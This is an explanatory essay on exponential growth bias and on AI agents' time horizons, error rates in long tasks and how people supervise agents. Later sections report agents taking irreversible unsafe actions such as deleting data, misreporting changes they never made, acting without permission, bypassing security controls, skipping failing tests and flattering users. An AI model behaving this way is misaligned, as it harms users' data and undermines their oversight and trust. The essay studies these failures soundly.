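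*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) describes the earlier results with a simple model. In a series that follows y = eᵇˣ, each value is eᵇ times the one before. People continued the series as if this factor were αeᵝᵇ, with α at 1 or slightly above and β usually below 0.2. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the yearly factor in the example drops from 2.7 to 1.2, so someone who continues from 148 reaches only about 400 by the tenth year.

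In this model, people expect exponential growth but far too little of it. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) instead defines the error as a tendency to "linearize" exponential functions. A single answer can't show which is right, because a straight line through the last two values of the series also falls far below 22,000, at about 610.

A short series of numbers can continue in more than one way, though. Real-world growth usually slows at some point, and anyone who expected that could reasonably answer well below 22,000. This objection is weaker for some later experiments, in which researchers stated the growth rate and people still got the answer wrong.

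Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that people made much smaller errors with decreasing series than with increasing ones, and about a quarter of those who saw numbers gave statistically correct answers. The number of people still unharmed by a repeated risk is also a decreasing series, which may be one reason McCloy and colleagues' participants did well when they followed the unharmed group, although they didn't have to rely on intuition.

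### Coronavirus cases in March 2020

In the second half of March 2020, known coronavirus cases in the United States were doubling about every three days. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies with Americans from those weeks.

In the first study, participants guessed the total number of cases on each of the past five days, and on average they underestimated the growth over that period by 45.7%. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they hadn't just misjudged the size of the outbreak. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did. Poor memory may explain some of the error, because a person who doesn't know the daily figures might guess a similar number for every day, which would also understate the growth.

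In the second study, some participants first read that many people wrongly assume linear growth, and that cases were doubling every three days. Their guesses came closer to the true curve, and they supported social distancing more than the others did. But the others hadn't read the doubling time, which is alarming and could have raised support by itself.

The third study dealt with this problem by giving everyone the current number of cases and the doubling time. One group estimated the number of cases after 15 days directly, and the other worked up to it in five three-day steps. The stepwise group's final estimates were 173% higher, or 2.7 times as high. Five doublings multiply the cases by 32, while linear growth multiplies them by six, so the estimates would have differed by a factor of more than five if the stepwise group had calculated correctly and the direct group had assumed linear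 growth. Either the steps didn't fully correct the error or the direct estimates weren't fully linear.

People who worked in steps were also more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. This result is less certain than the change in estimates. The p-values for support were 0.019 in the second study and 0.024 in the third, and the article's main text doesn't give the size of the increases. As in the first seat belt experiment, the researchers measured what people said rather than what they did.

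The steps helped people see what the stated growth rate implied, but not how long that rate would last, so a higher estimate is not always a better forecast. By the end of March, the United States had about 200,000 known cases. If that number had kept doubling every three days, it would have passed the country's whole population in about 32 days, so growth had to slow before then.

Earlier researchers had mostly found the error hard to correct. According to Lammers and colleagues, it persisted even when people had money at stake or mathematical training. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers, classed about a third of them as fully biased, and found that a simple graphical aid made no difference. Lammers and colleagues suggest that their own instructions worked because people cared about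 the virus and had seen it spread quickly elsewhere.

*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a German study, also found that educational messages reduced the bias and raised approval of distancing measures. Not everyone makes a large error to begin with. In *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing*, another German study from the pandemic, 39% of participants strongly underestimated the number of cases in an example of exponential growth.

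### Doubling times and graphs

A growth rate of 9% a day and a doubling time of about eight days describe the same epidemic, but people understand the doubling time better. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked participants to estimate the number of cases after 30 days. The correct answer was about 13,000. The median answer was 5,000 among people who saw the growth rate and 15,000 among those who saw the doubling time. The share who underestimated was 65% in the first group and 41% in the second.

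People given the doubling time therefore typically answered slightly too high. Rounding might explain this. Thirty days contain 3.75 eight-day doublings, and someone who rounds up to four gets 16 times the starting number instead of about 13.

People can also underestimate the benefit of slowing an epidemic. If the doubling time rises from three days to six, cases grow 32-fold in 30 days instead of 1,024-fold. In an earlier experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), most participants drastically underestimated such benefits when they saw daily growth rates and had to estimate the cases avoided. Showing doubling times instead reduced the error. Other participants estimated the time gained, which requires less calculation. In the example above, the time gained is 15 days, because the slower epidemic takes 30 days to grow 32-fold and the faster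 one takes 15.

Knowing about the bias did not prevent it. Among the people who estimated case numbers, 83% of those given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times thought others would answer too low.

Graphs have produced less consistent results. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended trends in scatterplots, and they extended straight lines precisely and with little bias. A logarithmic scale turns exponential growth into a straight line by giving every doubling the same height, so it should make the trend easier to extend. But a reader who overlooks the scale will mistake accelerating growth for steady growth. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* reports that linear and logarithmic scales can both mislead people when used in the wrong context. Teaching people to read such graphs may help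 some more than others. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people with more mathematical education learned more from a short lesson, although they had done no better before it.

### Savings and debt

At 5% compound interest, £1,000 grows to about £7,000 in 40 years. If it earned a flat £50 a year instead, it would reach £3,000. *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (McKenzie and Liersch, 2011) found that most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years.

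This could discourage people from saving and make debt look cheaper than it is. Stango and Zinman found that households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after controlling for many other characteristics. But the bias may not be the whole cause. Almenberg and Gerdes (2012), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Financial Literacy*, found that Swedish adults with a stronger bias also tended to know less about finance, and warned that research without good controls for financial literacy could give misleading results. Later research with such controls still found a link between the bias and retirement savings.

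### A measurement that doubles every four months

Exponential growth also affects how long a measurement of AI agents stays useful. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human would take. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can safely work alone.

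In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR researchers found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for the 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic estimated roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

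A two-hour horizon that doubles every four months reaches 16 hours in a year. Extending the first four months' rise, from two hours to four, in a straight line gives only eight. Using the old doubling time of seven months gives about six and a half, an even larger underestimate.

A company that bases a rule about autonomy on one year's measurement could therefore be using a figure eight times too low a year later. The growth comes from new models replacing old ones, so the rule becomes outdated when the company changes models. It may then be too strict about work the new agent does well, or too lax if it assumes that agents can't do something harmful that they now can. No one seems to have tested whether people who write such rules assume linear growth, though experiments on numbers and epidemics suggest they might.

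Even people who know the trend well can make forecasts that are too cautious. Ajeya Cotra of METR made forecasts about AI progress on 14 January 2026. A month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026) that those for software engineering "already feel much too conservative". She knew that the horizon was growing exponentially, so she was not assuming linear growth.

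The trend could slow down, as an epidemic does when it runs short of people to infect. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and that METR has seen no evidence of slowing. But an S-shaped curve also looks exponential at first, so we can't tell from the data when a slowdown might come.

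The longest horizons are also the least certain. METR warns that the tasks behind those estimates can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, which left too few failures to set an upper limit. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, a difference of nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of growth.

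METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

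Progress on companies' own work may be slower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that its agents had an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes on real research tasks, and that this horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, the agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months, even though the length they could complete 80% of the time may have grown slowly.

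## Errors in long tasks done by AI agents

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. If every hour of work carried the same risk of failure, they would have completed about 21% (0.46²) of tasks twice as long, but they completed 35%. The constant-risk formula underestimated the agents' success on these tasks, but it has greatly overestimated success on others.

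Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2023 that errors in language models compound as their output gets longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* explains that this argument holds only if each step has the same chance of being right, whatever happened before, and the model never corrects itself, so that a single error ruins the task.

A model can notice a mistake and go back when something outside the model, such as a failed test, exposes it. *The Horizon Gap* reports that without such a signal, models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it.

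### From step accuracy to task length

Suppose LeCun's assumptions hold and an agent gets each step right with probability p. Its chance of completing H steps is pᴴ. To find the length of task it completes with probability s, set pᴴ equal to s and take logarithms, which gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), or:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the task length H is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles H, even when the error rate is already small.

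| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 80% to 90% adds between three and four steps to the length of task it can finish half the time. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 624. A model can keep doubling its task length as its accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75%, but a test of single steps would make progress look as if it had nearly stopped. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* takes its title from this false impression.

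In every row, the 80% figure is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% figure. Anyone who has both figures for an agent can therefore test the formula without knowing the agent's accuracy, or even what counts as a step.

### Testing the half-life

Ord's half-life model, proposed in 2025, uses the same formula but counts minutes of skilled human work instead of steps. In this model, an agent's hazard rate is constant per minute, and its half-life is METR's 50% time horizon. Ord points out that the half-life is then also the median amount of further work the agent will complete before failing, from any point in a task. An agent with a one-hour half-life that has completed 50 minutes' worth of work would still have an even chance of completing another hour's worth.

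METR's measurements don't fit a constant rate well:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant rate | 80% horizon as measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older set of tasks) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 |

However, METR infers the 80% horizon from a fitted logistic curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The curve has a single slope, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts at roughly 0.6 on average. At that slope, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by e⁰·⁶, or 1.8. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80%, which is four-to-one odds, therefore means halving the task's length about 2.3 times, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is about 0.20. By that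 standard, the ratio for Mythos Preview is ordinary and the one for Opus 4.5 is unusually low.

Because the curve's slope is the same everywhere, results on very long tasks affect the 80% horizon. If an agent solves a few tasks far beyond its usual range, its curve gets flatter and its 80% horizon moves further below its 50% horizon, even if its record on short tasks hasn't changed. A few failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve.

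But the choice of curve can't account for ratios as low as these. At a constant hazard rate, doubling the length of a task at least doubles the odds of failure. With enough data, a logistic curve fitted to an agent with a true half-life would therefore have a slope of at least 0.69 and a ratio of at least 0.25. The measured ratios are lower, so either they are partly due to chance or the hazard rate differs between tasks.

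### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Two tasks that each take a person an hour can be very different for an AI agent. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is 44 minutes, or 0.15 times as long, although the hazard rate is constant within every task.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks show that difficulty varies a great deal. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a benchmark of retail customer-service tasks on which the model GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would succeed eight times out of eight on only 2% of them. The actual figure was 25%. METR's data show the same pattern. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites research finding that in 83% of sets of repeated runs, the agent either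 always solved the task or never did. If the runs were independent, this would happen in about 60% of sets.

This matters to anyone who uses an 80% horizon to limit unsupervised work, because the figure describes a mixture of tasks that the agent nearly always completes and tasks that it nearly always fails. *Within-task hazards* also cites an analysis in which allowing for differences in task difficulty changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

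### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which survival researchers use when a hazard changes over time:

chance of completing a task of length t = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

The scale λ sets how long tasks can be, and the shape k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Ord reports k values of about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for humans, and concludes that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. When k is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times as long as the 50% horizon.

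He expected Opus 4.5 to have a shape close to the human one because its 50% horizon was so much longer than its 80% horizon, but its estimated shape was similar to those of other agents. He suspects this is due to noise in the data.

*Within-task hazards* argues that Ord's conclusion doesn't follow, because the agent with two half-lives would also produce a k below 1 even though its risk never falls during a task. The paper proves that when the ratio of the two horizons is below 0.25, METR's type of curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Measuring the curve more precisely therefore wouldn't show which of these is happening.

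Running the same task twice can help show whether an agent's risk of failure rises as it works. If the risk per hour is constant, an agent that attempts each one-hour task twice should succeed both times as often as it completes a two-hour task in one attempt. If the risk rises, the second hour of a long task is more dangerous than the first, so succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be more common. The comparison works only if the spread of difficulty is the same for short tasks as for long ones.

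On this test, METR's data point towards a rising risk, if anything. *Within-task hazards* cites an estimate that for an agent to have an even chance of succeeding four times out of four, tasks must be 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than those it has an even chance of completing once. If the hazard were constant, they would have to be four times shorter. When the paper's own analysis compared runs from different batches, the 95% interval indicated a rising hazard for all five of the most capable models in METR's older data, including Opus 4.5. In the newer data, it did so for only three of the five models that allowed the comparison. The result disappeared for all ten leading models when the analysis used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, leaving out those with estimated times. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard.

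Even the positive results have two possible explanations. Errors may build up during a task, or a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an AI agent. METR doesn't run the same task at several lengths, so its data can't distinguish between the two.

The disagreement has large consequences for high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon would be:

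- about 14 minutes at a constant hazard rate
- about 5 minutes on a logistic curve with METR's average slope
- about 50 seconds on a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6

The 14 minutes are therefore only an illustration. All three curves pass through the same 50% point but differ where there is little data. An agent would have to complete about 300 tasks of a given length without a failure before anyone could be 95% confident that its success rate was above 99%. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

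### Making the same task longer

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports an experiment that avoids the problem of unequal tasks. The researchers gave language models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and every turn was equally hard.

Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, about half of the runs would still have been free of mistakes after 69 turns. Instead, accuracy on each turn fell as the run went on. The researchers scored each addition separately, so an earlier mistake in the total didn't count against later turns.

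These models answered without reasoning first. Models that reasoned before answering did far better. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 additions in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

Accuracy also fell in a study of nine mostly older models. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, analysed 10,664 runs on four kinds of artificial task and found that average accuracy per step dropped from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. He also concluded that success follows the simple formula, because it fitted better than two other curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Being the best of three curves doesn't make it a good fit, though. In one of the tasks, an agent follows a hidden chain of links, looking up each one with a tool. If the formula held, success at 16 steps would be the square of success at 8:

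| Model | Success at 8 steps | Formula's prediction for 16 | Success at 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 2% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 0.5% | 13% |

The other three models never succeeded at 8 steps. The three strongest models got worse much faster than the formula predicts. The weaker models' results mean little, because every figure is a multiple of one fifteenth and so probably comes from only 15 runs.

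Other parts of the paper are harder to trust. Mittal uses an average accuracy of 61% per step to project a success rate of 42% over 8 steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. Mittal also writes that eight of the nine models were perfect or nearly perfect on the shortest chain, but the table shows seven. The drop from 58% to 44% may include some errors counted more than once, because a wrong balance early in a bookkeeping task can make every later balance wrong. The word-list experiment is better evidence that accuracy falls.

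Longer tasks can also bring new kinds of error. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success fell sharply with length, and bad plans and forgotten requirements came to dominate the failures. A short task gives an agent little to plan or forget, so its accuracy there is a poor measure of how well it will avoid these errors. The number of steps also did not reliably predict failure across domains. A robot that could reliably move one block might fail completely at three moves in a row, while web agents coped with similar numbers of steps.

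In some domains, agents do almost as well on long tasks as on short ones. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks in three domains, for a total of 23,392 runs. The shortest tasks would take a person up to five minutes and the longest at least two hours. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score, which gives credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

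If 0.90 were the success rate on a five-minute task, a constant risk per minute would reduce it to 8% at two hours. For document processing, the same calculation gives less than 0.1%. Partial credit makes the scores fall more slowly than success rates would, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly flat line. A better explanation is that the time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to fail. Comparing five long documents might take a person hours, but it might take an agent only a few more actions than comparing two short ones.

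### What happens after a mistake

The formula treats every error as a fresh accident, but in real runs they come in bunches. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use (tasks in a terminal) and science. Two people independently located the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from a solution. For the first two domains, the researchers also had labels for every later step:

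| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a mistake | 72% | 19% |

Another wrong step was 11 to 14 times as likely after a wrong one. Differences in difficulty between tasks could produce much of this pattern, even if one error doesn't cause the next. Suppose an agent has an error rate of 1% per step in nine runs out of ten and 40% in the tenth, and that errors within a run are independent. Most wrong steps then come from the hard runs, so a step is wrong 33% of the time after an error and 3.5% of the time after a correct step.

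There is experimental evidence that errors can cause further errors, at least in some models. In the word-list task, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* replaced a model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reason before answering were not affected. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the history contained no errors, so length alone also reduced accuracy.

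The last row of the table matters most in practice. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases, yet usually solved the task because a failing test or an error message led them to a fix. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had no such feedback to help them fix it. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

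A small extension of the formula shows how much repair is worth. Suppose a new error starts with probability e at each step, and the agent repairs it with probability r before it ruins the task. The chance of a fatal error per step is then e(1 − r), and the chance of completing n steps is:

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With an error rate of 3.0% per step and no repair, the software agents would have an even chance of completing a 23-step task. If they repair 72% of their errors, the fatal error rate drops to 0.84% per step, and the task length at which they have an even chance rises to 82 steps. For computer use, a repair rate of 19% raises that length only from 13 steps to 16. These figures are rough, because Rahman and colleagues measured how often a run with at least one mistake ended in success, not how often agents repaired each error. The two domains also had different tasks and agents, so feedback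 may not explain the whole difference.

An agent can complete a task and still cause harm along the way. An audit of the runs found 65 unsafe actions, such as deleting data, and 75% of them were irreversible. Some of the unsafe actions occurred in runs that passed.

When agents fail to repair an error, it has often been present for most of the run. Wang and colleagues, whose paper on dependable agents described the "Alex Turner" case, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the 88 runs where they could measure it, the error typically entered about 18% of the way through. That figure may make errors look earlier than they were, because a run that has gone wrong may drag on, as that one did. Even so, the agents usually had plenty of time to notice. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the end, but in most of these no agent acted on it. Somebody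 or something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed it. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the underlying mistaken belief.

These figures don't measure how often agents recover, because the sample contains only failures. An AI model did the labelling, and the step it marked as the start of the error was within one step of the human label in 59% of cases.

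### Where the formula is too hopeful and where it is too gloomy

Repairing errors makes long runs safer than the formula predicts, especially in software with good tests. It can also help if errors are bunched together. If the software agents' errors follow the pattern in the table, about 4.8% of steps are wrong on average, and 43% of 28-step runs contain no errors, compared with 25% if errors occurred independently at the same average rate. But the remaining runs contain more errors each, which may make them harder to correct.

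An agent's accuracy can fall during a long task, its errors can cause further errors, and it can fail at planning or memory in ways that short tasks never reveal. If these problems outweigh repair, someone who measures the agent's accuracy over ten steps and extrapolates to a hundred will be too optimistic. That seems most likely when a task needs a long plan and nothing in the environment shows whether the plan is working.

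Because tasks differ in difficulty, a constant-rate formula based on the 50% horizon underestimates success on longer tasks and overestimates it on shorter ones. For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts success on 6% of tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon, while a logistic curve through METR's two figures gives about 31%. On 27-minute tasks, the formula predicts a 6% failure rate, while METR estimates 20%. People who want reliable unsupervised work will mostly choose tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon, where the formula understates the risk.

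## How people supervise AI agents as they gain experience

An agent's failure rate on a long task is hard to predict, so people mostly learn from experience how closely to watch their agents. The best data on this comes from programmers, and much of it was collected by Anthropic, which sells them a programming agent called Claude Code. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. When Anthropic collected its data, users had to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent at any time.

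According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work an agent does between a user's message and its next stop.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

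Experienced users would then be supervising differently rather than less carefully, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer watching. If their turns contain twice as many actions as beginners' turns do, experienced users interrupt less often per action. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

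The experienced users may also be unusual. The analysis covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. This group also excludes people who gave up on the agent early, for example because it deleted their files.

*SWE-chat*, a Stanford study by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), provides a partial check from outside Anthropic. It analysed almost 18,000 sessions shared by open-source programmers, with about 69% of the data coming from Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. In another 45.7%, they pushed back by correcting or rejecting the agent's work or reporting that it had failed. They therefore supervised mainly by reacting to what the agent had already done, which works for code they can still change but is too late if the agent has deleted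 a database.

### Learning or luck

Users who have seen an agent complete hundreds of tasks may watch it less because they have learned which ones it handles well and can save their attention for the others. But they may also be giving too little weight to rare events they haven't experienced, like a homeowner who drops flood insurance after several dry years.

Some of Anthropic's internal data support the first explanation. Between August and December 2025, interventions by its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An agent that fails less often should need fewer interventions. But it is hard to tell from a success rate how likely rare accidents are, and Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

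The Stanford data are less reassuring. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code users saved to their projects rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Users kept 65% of what the agent wrote in these sessions, compared with 56% when they shared the writing with the agent. Baumann and colleagues warn that the higher figure could reflect either better code or less scrutiny. An automated scan found about 3.2 times as many new security vulnerabilities per line in these sessions as in the shared ones, which suggests less scrutiny. However, users may let an agent write everything mainly when security matters little.

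### How users judge an agent's failures

If people became more cautious after an agent let them down, experience would partly correct itself. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied failures in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect. They collected 163,487 posts from the discussion site Reddit and found 6,623 descriptions of such failures, which they sorted into 23 categories in seven groups:

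| Group of failures | Share of reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor use of time and resources | 29.0% | Running on without making progress |
| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | Departing from a plan the user approved |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | Reporting a change it never made |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Taking a consequential action without asking |
| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | Flattery, or unwarranted confidence |
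| Exposing information | 2.5% | Revealing customers' names |
| Appearing to succeed without doing the job | 1.9% | Skipping a failing test instead of fixing the code |

These shares describe what people complain about, not how often each failure happens. The researchers also surveyed 73 frequent agent users, 45% of them software engineers. Each person rated short scenarios from five of the categories on scales from 1 to 5, so 14 to 17 people judged each category.

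People rated an agent's failures as most serious when it bypassed security controls (an average of 4.2) or exposed information (4.1). Misstating what tools it had (1.8), asking for unnecessary permission (1.9) and stopping too early (2.4) were among the least serious. People were also least willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed security controls. Their willingness averaged 2.1, which was 0.9 points lower than for the other failures.

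People expected the failures they judged more serious to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 across the categories. A user who has never seen an agent bypass a security control therefore can't be sure that it hasn't done so. Users may also forget failures they did notice, which would make the agent's record look even better. At the start of the survey, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure of this kind. Nobody mentioned excessive praise or apologies, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated that category had experienced it.

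People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious than those who merely thought it plausible, and were 0.9 points more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues compare this to how people give less weight to a risk they learn about from experience than to one they read about. The comparison is loose, because participants rated how bad a failure was, not how likely it was. Those who had experienced one may have had a mild case, or learned how to fix it. The survey also recruited frequent users, so it would have missed anyone who stopped using agents after a severe failure.

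### Trust carried over from another task

A user's trust in an AI on one task may also come from experience with it on a different kind of task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks. It was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying order. In each round they either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

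Participants carried their estimates over from one task to the next. When their estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next was about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants used the same assistant throughout and couldn't know that the researchers had set its accuracy separately for each task. But the carry-over did mislead them, and it could also mislead someone who gives an agent access to their email because it writes good code.

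Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The researchers calculated the correct change by asking participants in advance how one right or wrong answer would change their minds. Suppose someone starts at 50% and holds that view as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. One correct answer should raise their estimate by 4.5 points, but a typical participant would have raised it by only about 2.4.

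People who learn slowly are less likely to become reckless after a few good results, but they will also be slow to lose trust when an agent gets worse or moves on to harder work.

Participants' estimates also affected what they delegated. With each 10-point rise in the estimate, the odds of letting the assistant answer were about 17% to 20% higher. At a given estimate, people who were more confident in their own ability delegated less.

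All of this concerns frequent errors with immediate feedback. Even at its most accurate, the assistant was wrong in one round out of ten. A failure that happens once in 1,000 rounds would have a 97% chance of not appearing in the 30 rounds each person played.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose an agent completes 100 runs without a failure, and the runs are independent and equally risky. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which a record this good would happen only 5% of the time:

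(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 100 × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3, so p is about 3%. After n safe runs, the upper limit on p is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The agent may be far safer, but 100 safe runs don't rule out a 3% failure rate.

A user deciding whether to leave the agent alone may care more about the next 100 runs. Laplace's rule, which gave a resident of Vesuvius about a 50% chance of another 20 years without an eruption, gives a similar answer here. It starts with a uniform prior, meaning that before the first run every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After n safe runs, the plausibility of each rate p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and multiplying by n + 1 makes the total equal 1. The chance of m more safe runs is then the average of (1 − p)ᵐ, weighted by these plausibilities:

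∫₀¹ (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 100 safe runs, the chance that the next 100 will all be safe is 101/201, or about 50%. A longer safe record is no more likely to be repeated in full. After 1,000 safe runs, the chance that the next 1,000 will all be safe is still about 50%.

The uniform prior is pessimistic for an agent that has already passed other tests. A user with better information beforehand depends less on the agent's record of safe runs. Suppose a user knows that the agent is one of two equally common types, which fail on 0.1% and 2% of runs. After 100 safe runs, there is an 87% chance that it is the safer type and an 81% chance that the next 100 runs will all be safe.

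By the rule of three, a user with 50 clean sessions can rule out a failure rate above about 6% per session, and one with 750 can rule out anything above 0.4%. So experienced users have better reason to trust an agent than beginners do. A 0.4% failure rate would be excellent for formatting mistakes but terrible for the loss of a company's data. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean sessions.

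Past sessions also have to resemble future ones to be a useful guide to how much supervision an agent needs. Fifty short, closely supervised tasks are little evidence of how an agent will do on an overnight job. A new model may behave differently from the one used in those sessions, so the count of past sessions should at least partly start again when the model changes.

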